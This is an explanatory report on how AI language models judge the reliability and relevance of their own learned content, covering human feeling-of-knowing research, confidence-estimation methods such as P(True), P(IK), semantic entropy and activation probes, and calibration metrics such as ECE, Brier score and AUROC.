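# How AI Systems Judge the Reliability and Relevance of Their Own Learned Content

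## What does it mean for a model to judge its own knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text one piece at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. It also learns facts from that writing, along with errors, rumours and information that has since gone out of date. This stored material is the model's learned content. Researchers who study self-assessment in language models ask how well a model can judge which of its learned content is reliable, and when that content is relevant to a user's question.

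According to Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, a model's judgement of its own knowledge can determine whether it answers at all, looks the answer up first, or passes the question to a stronger model. A poor judgement can lead to confident wrong answers, or to refusals of questions the model would have answered correctly. Researchers disagree about how good these judgements are. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that some studies conclude that models have a working sense of the limits of their knowledge while others conclude that they don't, and attributed part of the disagreement to differences in method.

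### How a model stores and uses what it has learned

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anna Keller, an invented chemist, was born in 1902 in Königsberg, a city in the German province of East Prussia. When a prompt ends in "Anna Keller came from", a model might give a probability of 0.6 to the token that begins "Königsberg", 0.2 to "Berlin", and spread the rest over thousands of others. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, which is only loosely related to whether the resulting statement is true. A model that could continue equally well with "Königsberg" or "East Prussia" splits its probability between them, so it looks undecided even though both are correct.

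The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay the same while people use the model. Learned content is stored in the parameters, but there is no separate record of Keller's name, her birthplace and the source of the information, so a model cannot simply look up where a piece of content came from.

Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes as it reads a particular text. They depend on the model's parameters and on its context, meaning the text it receives at the time of use, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Most current models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers, each of which passes a fixed-length list of these numbers to the next. In LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. Seo, Lee and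 Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that these lists encode the meaning of the question and carry information about the answer the model has yet to give. If a model has anything like an inner sign that it knows Keller's birthplace, the activations are the place to look for it.

Training starts with a long stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next token in existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that really came next more probable. The technical paper *Why language models hallucinate* says that this text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", but argues that models would produce errors even if the text contained none. OpenAI's shorter article of the same name, written for general readers, explains that large pretrained models rarely misspell a word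 or leave a bracket open because spelling and brackets follow regular patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a chatbot in the article's example gave three wrong dates for one real person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, conclude that next-word training by itself creates a statistical pressure towards such confident falsehoods, called hallucinations.

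Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In other parts, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

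Post-training can change what a model knows without a matching change in its judgement of what it knows. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and answers, and accuracy rose in all seven. But in six, the yes-or-no judgements of what they could answer became worse at separating the questions they got right from the ones they got wrong.

### Reliability and relevance

Suppose the pretraining text held four biographies of Keller that name Königsberg as her birthplace and one web page that names Berlin. Reliability concerns whether "Königsberg" is true, and the evidence is the number, quality and agreement of the sources. Relevance concerns whether the content, true or false, applies to what the user wants to know. It does not apply if the user means a young swimmer who shares the chemist's name. If the user asks which country the birthplace is in, the answer depends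 on the date. The city was in Germany in 1902 and is now in Russia, called Kaliningrad since the Soviet authorities renamed it in 1946. If the user asks where Keller grew up, even a correct birthplace does not answer the question.

A model can get either judgement wrong while getting the other right. If it answers "Königsberg" when the user means the swimmer, it has applied sound content to the wrong person. If it picks out the right Keller but has learned from the Berlin page, it has the right person but unsound content. The user sees a wrong city in both cases, but better training text would help only in the second. If an attached document gives the city as Riga, the model also has to weigh its learned content against that document, which may be accurate and about the swimmer.

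Most experiments do not separate the two and score only the end product. Fu and colleagues define the task with two quantities. For a question *q*, *Y*(*q*) is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, when it always picks the most probable next token. *J*(*q*), a number from 0 to 1, is the model's judgement of whether it can answer correctly. Good self-assessment means that *J* follows *Y*. They call it an illusion when the model judges that it can answer but is wrong, and an omission when it judges that it cannot but would have been right.

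Both quantities are specific to one model with one set of parameters. Retraining the model may change *Y* for the same question. For this reason, Seo and colleagues object to SelfAware, a set of test questions that a model must sort into answerable and unanswerable. One of the unanswerable questions is "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same for any model or person, however much they have learned about mountains. A model can find the label by reading the question carefully, so doing well on the test shows little about how well it judges its own knowledge.

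### Judging before, judging after, and acting on the judgement

*The Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 2000) gives the example of a student who must answer eight of twelve exam questions and has to guess, before writing anything, which eight will go well. The same student may later see that a half-finished answer lacks essential details and cross it out. Models can make both kinds of judgement, but they have different information for each. Before answering, a model has the question and the activations it has triggered. Afterwards, it also has the answer. Seo and colleagues prefer the earlier judgement as a test of self-knowledge because the task becomes more like reading comprehension once the answer is visible. Any competent reader could object to a birthplace that contradicts the rest of the reply. Their preference is reasonable for isolating self-knowledge, but the later judgement is still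 useful because attempting an answer can turn up evidence that the question alone did not.

A model can also judge its ability to solve a problem while it is writing the solution. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, write out solutions to mathematics problems and asked it at successive points in each solution whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew longer, the average score moved towards 1 on problems where the model's final verdict was yes and towards 0 where it was no. The scores were compared with the model's own final verdict, so the result shows growing certainty but not whether that certainty was justified.

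Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is assessing one's own knowledge, from control, which is using that assessment to guide behaviour. In people the two are tightly linked. Koriat describes an experiment in which students first had to answer every general-knowledge question and rate their confidence, and then chose which answers to volunteer under a payment scheme that rewarded accuracy. The correlation between confidence and willingness to volunteer an answer was 0.93 when they picked from given options and 0.97 when they recalled the answer unaided. Language models do not necessarily have this link. A model's activations may distinguish well between what it knows and what it does not, even if it has learned in training to answer everything in the same assured tone.

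Monitoring and control together are usually called metacognition, but writers on language models use the word loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition. Many authors use it to mean that a model reflects on an answer and revises it. Others reserve it for cases where a model uses its internal representations to evaluate its competence, or changes its strategy when the task changes. One group defines "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Seo and colleagues consider "metacognition" an inaccurate term for self-knowledge because in psychology it refers to conscious thought. In this report, metacognition means that a model monitors what it knows and uses the result, without implying anything about consciousness.

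### Three routes to "I know this"

Suppose a model judges, correctly, that it can name Anna Keller's birthplace. It could have reached that judgement in at least three ways.

- **An internal signal about the answer.** The question brings "Königsberg" to the fore in the model's activations, these differ according to whether retrieval succeeds or fails, and the judgement depends on that difference.
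- **A familiarity cue.** Keller's name, or chemistry in general, appeared often in the training text. The judgement follows from the well-known name, and would have been the same if no page had ever mentioned a birthplace.
- **Recalled facts about one's strengths.** The model has learned, from writing about language models or from post-training, that models do well on prominent scientists. It applies the rule to Keller as it might apply it to some other model.

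Psychologists had to distinguish the same possibilities in human memory. The feeling of knowing is the sense that an answer is in one's memory even though one cannot currently recall it. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) tested this feeling in two experiments, in which 22 and 16 people predicted whether they would recognise answers they had failed to recall. Their predictions were fairly accurate. To explain this, Hart proposed an internal monitor that directly detects whether a memory is there, which would save people from searching for things they never learned.

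Later experiments counted against a direct reading of memory. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on multiplication problems such as 23 × 27, then asked them to decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer or would have to work it out. They varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. The sense of knowing tracked exposure to the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. In the same year, Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used pairs of words, with one as the question and the other as the answer. People who had recently rated a question word for pleasantness had a stronger feeling of knowing but recalled no more answers. Generating the answer word instead of reading it improved recall but didn't make people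 feel surer about the answers they missed. A third experiment was less clear, because prior exposure to the answers also raised the feeling of knowing. When the experimenters removed a flaw in its design, that effect disappeared and the effect of the question words remained.

Even irrelevant surroundings can raise a person's feeling of knowing. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, showed people word pairs over photographs of landscapes, buildings and animals. Later, a familiar photograph behind the question word raised the feeling of knowing without making the judgements more accurate.

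Koriat argues that people base the feeling of knowing on whatever comes to mind as they search their memory, such as a first letter or a related name, and on how easily it comes. They cannot check whether these fragments are correct, but the feeling is usually right because most of what people remember is correct. When the fragments are misleading, so is the feeling. In one experiment, the surer people were of knowing an answer, the less likely they were to know it. These fragments fall somewhere between an internal signal and a familiarity cue, since they concern the answer but don't guarantee that it is correct. A signal in a model's activations could have the same defect, and reflect how much material a question activates rather than whether the material is correct.

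People also use general beliefs about themselves to judge whether they know something. Koriat (1995) gives the example "I know very little about South Africa", a belief that can lead someone to conclude they don't know an answer before searching their memory.

### Why the three can earn the same score

An ordinary test, which compares a model's judgements of its own knowledge with its actual answers, can give the same score whether those judgements rest on familiarity, a learned rule or an internal signal. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplaces of 100 famous scientists and 100 little-known local politicians, and answers correctly for 90 of the scientists and 20 of the politicians. If it judges by familiarity, it predicts that it will be right about every scientist and wrong about every politician. Those predictions are correct for 90 scientists and 80 politicians, or 85 per cent of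 the 200 questions. A learned rule, "good at famous scientists, poor at local politicians", produces the same 200 predictions. An internal signal that is wrong on 30 of the questions also scores 85 per cent.

Only an internal signal could identify some of the 10 scientists whose birthplace the model gets wrong, or some of the 20 politicians whose birthplace it knows. Seo and colleagues call reliance on topic the domain shortcut, and give the example of a model that is strong in science and weak in history. A model can also rely on the form of a question, because a guess between two options is right about half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost never right. Tests that distinguish an internal signal from these shortcuts therefore need cases where the two would lead to different judgments.

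An outside observer with the question list and the model's past results could also reach 85 per cent in this example, without seeing the model's activations. Researchers are therefore interested in privileged access, which is information about a model's own state that the model can use but an observer of its behaviour cannot. People seem to have some privileged access to their own states. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (1993), Jameson, Nelson and colleagues asked 106 people which unanswered questions they would later get right on a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were better than those of observers who had watched them try to answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results for language models as mixed.

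Some researchers ask for more than privileged access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reserve the word introspection for reports that come from a second-order representation, which is about the model's own processing and not merely part of it. They point out that a model also uses its internal states to classify a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Self-evaluation, as the term is used here, requires only that a model draw on its own internal state to judge its own knowledge. A judgement based on an internal signal about Keller's birthplace would qualify, even if the model had no further representation of itself as knowing the birthplace, but a judgement based only on her famous name would not.

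## How can a model's confidence be obtained?

A language model's reply may not indicate how likely it is to be correct. Researchers therefore have to construct a confidence score from the model's outputs or activations, and their options depend on how much access they have to the model. Anyone who can send a question can ask the model how sure it is, or repeat the question and compare the replies. Some companies also return the probabilities of the output tokens. Only people who run the model themselves can read its activations. The methods also differ in how much computation they need, which researchers often count in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of a text through the network's layers.

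Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced or tested many of the methods still in use in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They compared four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used models straight from pretraining, so the results may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

### The probability of the answer tokens

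The score that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigned to its own answer while writing it, since this needs no extra forward pass. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a model writes "Königsberg" as three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the score is 0.49. Since no factor exceeds 1, longer answers tend to score lower whether or not they are true. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is the cube root of the product, or 0.79.

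When a model answers in free form, it also splits its probability among different wordings, such as "Königsberg" and "East Prussia". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to produce a letter. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen label by the total for all permitted labels. If A gets 0.6 and the other three letters share 0.2, the score for A is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. In the paper's comparisons, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the undivided probability did.

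Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options, meaning that about 70 per cent of the options to which a model gave a probability of about 70 per cent were correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model picked that option too rarely. Choosing it requires rejecting every other option, rather than just picking the one that looks best.

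Post-training can distort these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities were badly calibrated in models they tested after reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers. Flattening all the probabilities by one fixed rule largely fixed this. Xie and colleagues attribute the distortion to the fact that such training raises the probability of whatever earns reward and is not designed to match probabilities to how often answers are right.

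The token probabilities of an answer also depend on the prompt before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models to four sets of questions fixed and changed only the prompt. The average confidence score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A chat model probably tends to reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which would make a two-word answer improbable even if the model "knows" it.

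The ranking of the answers also changed. Kim and Kang measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction and little from where in the conversation the answer began.

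### P(True): rating a proposed answer

P(True) turns an open question into a choice between two tokens. The model first proposes an answer. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and chooses whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence score is the probability of "(A)". Because the model is rating one fixed text, probability is no longer split among different wordings of the answer. The method requires one more forward pass and access to token probabilities.

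Kadavath and colleagues found that without solved examples in the prompt, the model's scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 per cent. Adding twenty examples improved calibration considerably but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it rated one of them also helped. For example, when the model rated "James Monroe" as the third US president, the prompt would also list its answer "Thomas Jefferson" twice. Showing sampled answers worked well for short answers but less well for code and long mathematical solutions. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct substantially more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models.

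Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. This is unsurprising, since a model checks a mistake using the same learned content that produced it. If a model answers "Berlin" because it learned from the faulty web page about Anna Keller, the same page can make "Berlin" look true when the model checks its answer.

Chat models are also more confident in an answer when it is marked as their own. Their input labels which words came from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured six models' confidence in identical answers placed in either the user's or the assistant's turn. P(True) was on average 0.16 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence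 without retraining.

P(True) refers to several different measurements. *Know When You're Wrong* uses the words "Yes" and "No" and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant that counts how often the model replies "True" when asked repeatedly. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that also read images, uses one-letter replies and includes upper- and lower-case forms in the calculation, with and without a space or brackets, because each form may be a different token. According to *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the benefit of P(True) depends on the task, the model and the wording of the prompt, and plain answer probability sometimes does better.

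### P(IK): estimating "I know" before answering

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a prediction that the model is trained to make from the question alone. To build the training data, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small output layer, called a value head, to the model and fine-tuned both together to predict these labels. After training, they read the score at the last token of the question. They had also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain.

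Preparation takes a lot of compute because it involves generating many answers per question and a round of fine-tuning. After that, each score needs only one forward pass over the question.

The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Some of this ability transferred to tasks absent from the fine-tuning:

| Test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
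|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Predicting a passage's missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The four training tasks were the first four in the list, so the word problems were new to the model in both cases. Larger models transferred better. Calibration transferred worse than the ranking did. On the missing-word task, for example, the model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything.

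P(IK) also rose when the model was given helpful context, although the training questions had none. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18 per cent when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78 per cent. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK), and hints meant for other problems lowered it. Wrong hints led to a lower P(IK) than correct ones but still partly misled the model.

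P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The scores therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the differences were small, at about 0.06.

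A high P(IK) does not always imply knowledge. A model asked for any composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three-quarters of the time if it picks numbers at random. P(IK) also does not depend on the answer the model then gives, so if a model answers "Königsberg" on one occasion and "Berlin" on the next, both answers get the same score. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, sampled ten answers per question from 11 models and measured how much more a confidence score changed between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases. The result for P(IK) was 0.00.

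### Verbal confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model. The prompt can request an answer and a probability together, or show the model its earlier answer and ask for a rating. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of probabilities. This method works with any chatbot, uses only a few extra tokens, and is often the only practical choice for closed models.

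The stated number is generated text, and a model may have learned to sound sure in general. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time. Larger models can do this too. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to rate its answers to one set of exam-style questions from 0 to 100, and over 98 per cent of the ratings were 100. Such scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Phrases can also be unreliable, because even the largest pretrained models that Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* did not accurately represent what confidence expressions mean.

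Kim and Kang also asked models to rate answers that the experimenters supplied. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, models gave the dataset's main form of the answer 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. Spelling could therefore affect confidence more than correctness did, since across Kim and Kang's question sets, models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one.

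Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, this verbal confidence generally predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Verbal confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability.

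Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got far better results from the same kind of question. On 99 trivia questions, the confidence that models stated with their answers had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. The models differed from Kumaran's, and the questions were much easier for them. Accuracy was above 90 per cent, compared with 29 to 65 per cent in Kumaran's main experiments. The AUROC figures are imprecise because one model made only nine errors and the other eight, but they show that verbal confidence can be informative in recent models, at least when most of the questions are easy.

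### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model names a different city each time, it is probably guessing. Agreement methods use this pattern and ignore anything the model says about its confidence. With a fixed list of options there is no need to repeat the question, because the option probabilities already give the share of each answer that repetition would produce. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, define output consistency as

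consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

Here *M* is the number of options, *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*, and *H* is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Suppose the four options have probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, *H* is about 0.59 and log 4 is about 1.39, so consistency is about 0.58. Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. Accuracy is therefore 0.85 if the favoured option is correct and 0.05 if it is wrong, but consistency is about 0.58 either way, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer. Yax and colleagues found many medical questions on which Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, reliably picked the same wrong option.

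Free-form answers have no fixed list, so researchers sample several replies and compare them. Comparing exact words would treat "Königsberg" and "She was born in Königsberg" as a disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. The procedure has three steps:

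1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose.
3. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy over groups. If token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the answers.

If seven of ten answers mean Königsberg, two mean Berlin and one means Riga, the semantic entropy is about 0.80. If all ten were worded differently, counting each wording separately would give 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers. A low semantic entropy means the model's answers mostly have the same meaning.

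The grouping rule may count two correct answers as a disagreement when only one implies the other. "Königsberg" implies "East Prussia" for anyone who knows the geography, but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar case in which some answers stated a full date and others only the year. Long texts need more work, so for biographies the researchers split the text into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

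Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier on the model's activations. The models, such as LLaMA 2, were from 2023. Farquhar and colleagues intended semantic entropy only for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. It cannot detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

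Such repeated errors were common in the more recent models that Meyer and colleagues tested. They drew three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the first. All three matched in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. The count's AUROC was only 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. Using three samples and simple text matching is cruder than semantic entropy, but better grouping would not help when every answer is the same mistake. Varying the question may help more than repeating it. Kissling and colleagues got their best-calibrated scores from methods that accounted for inconsistency between rephrased statements.

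### Probes on activations

A probe estimates a model's confidence from its activations instead of its words. To build one, a researcher collects questions with the model's answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and records the activations at one layer and one token position. A small classifier then learns a weight for each activation. For a new answer, it multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a confidence score between 0 and 1. Once trained, the probe takes almost no extra compute to run, but the method requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

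Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used an even simpler method. Using fifty questions, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers, then scored each new answer by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction. The direction for school science questions was nearly at right angles to the one for questions that invite common misconceptions, and did not transfer to those questions. An early version of the paper reported large gains over token probability, but the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

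A probe's position determines what it can detect. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, a probe at the end of the answer had a sensitivity to changes in the answer's meaning of 0.21 on science questions and 0.10 on questions about entities of varying popularity. P(IK), which reads the end of the question, had zero sensitivity to them.

A probe will use any feature that correlates with correctness in its training examples, including the topic or the fame of the person in the question, so researchers need to compare its performance with that of simpler predictors. In small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations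 to information from the model's output raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596, with the smallest gains on a task where the output alone already gave nearly perfect predictions.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared probes of a model's activations with answer length, token confidence and question difficulty as predictors of whether an answer was correct. Early in the model's reasoning, the activations added little to what difficulty already predicted across different questions. They could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do. This suggests that probes detect some information about the particular attempt, even where most of their overall score comes from information about the question.

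### Why the methods disagree

Suppose a model answers "Berlin" every time someone asks for Keller's birthplace, so agreement is perfect. The token probability of "Berlin" may be only 0.5, because the model could also have begun its answer with "She was born". P(IK) may be low because the model did badly on little-known chemists in training, while the verbal confidence is 95 per cent because post-training favoured an assured tone. The scores differ because they measure different things, and only the low P(IK) would give the user reason to doubt the answer.

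How researchers measure confidence can also change which method looks best. In 8 of Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt used to read the token probability determined whether verbal confidence or token probability did better. When models chose a letter instead of writing a free answer, the better method by AUROC never changed. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, such as the chance of being wrong instead of right. The wording alone moved between 4 and 9 per cent of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that withholds answers below a threshold therefore needs that threshold to be set with the prompt it will use in practice.

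Xia and colleagues compared ten methods and found that none was best on every measure. The computation listed below is in addition to writing the answer once.

| Method | Access required | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | Depends on wording, length and the preceding prompt |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One forward pass | Favours the model's own answers |
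| P(IK) | Model parameters, for fine-tuning | Many sampled answers and training, then one forward pass | Ignores the answer actually given |
| Verbal confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Often near the maximum; sensitive to phrasing |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers | Misses errors the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities for the full version | About ten answers, plus grouping | Misses repeated errors; grouping can fail |
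| Probe | Activations | Labelled examples and training, then very little | May read topic or difficulty; transfers poorly |

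## How is the quality of a model's confidence scored?

Researchers mark a model's answers right or wrong and check how well its confidence scores match the results. They have several ways of measuring this, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose Model A and Model B each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of them are right. Model B gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.6.

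### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual rate of success. A single answer is simply right or wrong, so researchers sort answers with similar confidence into groups called bins. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ⱼ / *n*) × |accⱼ − confⱼ|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n*ⱼ is the number in bin *j*, accⱼ is the share of that bin's answers that are right, and confⱼ is their average confidence. Model A is right 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 40 per cent of the time at 0.6, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Model B is right 60 per cent of the time at 0.6, so its ECE is 0, the best possible, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

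ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Model A's gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

### The Brier score

The Brier score penalises each answer separately, so it needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

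Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Model A's ten penalties total 2.25, for a score of 0.225, and Model B's total 2.4, for a score of 0.24. Lower is better, so Model A scores better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score when its stated confidence matches its own estimate of the probability that an answer is right. If that estimate is 60 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 for a stated confidence of 1. If the errors were not squared, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.40, so exaggerating would give a better score. With ECE, a model can get a perfect score by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Model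 B does.

The Brier score mixes several things together, but it can be taken apart. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the formula as *O* + *C* − *R*:

- *O* is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. It is 0.24 for both models.
- *C* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. It is 0.025 for Model A and 0 for Model B.
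- *R*, called resolution, is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy. It is 0.04 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

Poor calibration adds 0.025 to Model A's Brier score, but the score is also 0.04 lower because the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are right more often than those it gives with 0.6. Relabelling its 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.6 as 0.4 would reduce its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.20.

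Because *O* depends only on accuracy, comparing Brier scores between models of different accuracy can be misleading. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of a model that guesses at random among four options and states 25 per cent confidence. Model B scores worse, at 0.24, although it is just as well calibrated and right more than twice as often. This is because outcomes are harder to predict at 60 per cent accuracy than at 25 per cent.

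### AUROC and accuracy after abstention

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers compute it from all the pairs of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Model A has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. All of Model B's pairs are tied, so it scores 0.5.

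The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a researcher plots the share of right answers above each possible threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. Model A gave 0.9 to four of its six right answers and one of its four wrong ones, which puts a point at (0.25, 0.67). The area under the lines from (0, 0) through that point to (1, 1) is 0.71.

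AUROC uses only the order of the confidence scores. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who gives 100 per cent to every right answer and 99 per cent to every wrong one. That person's AUROC is a perfect 1, but anyone who took the 99 per cent at face value would trust every mistake. A developer who knows the pattern can set a threshold between the two values, but a user who sees one answer at a time cannot.

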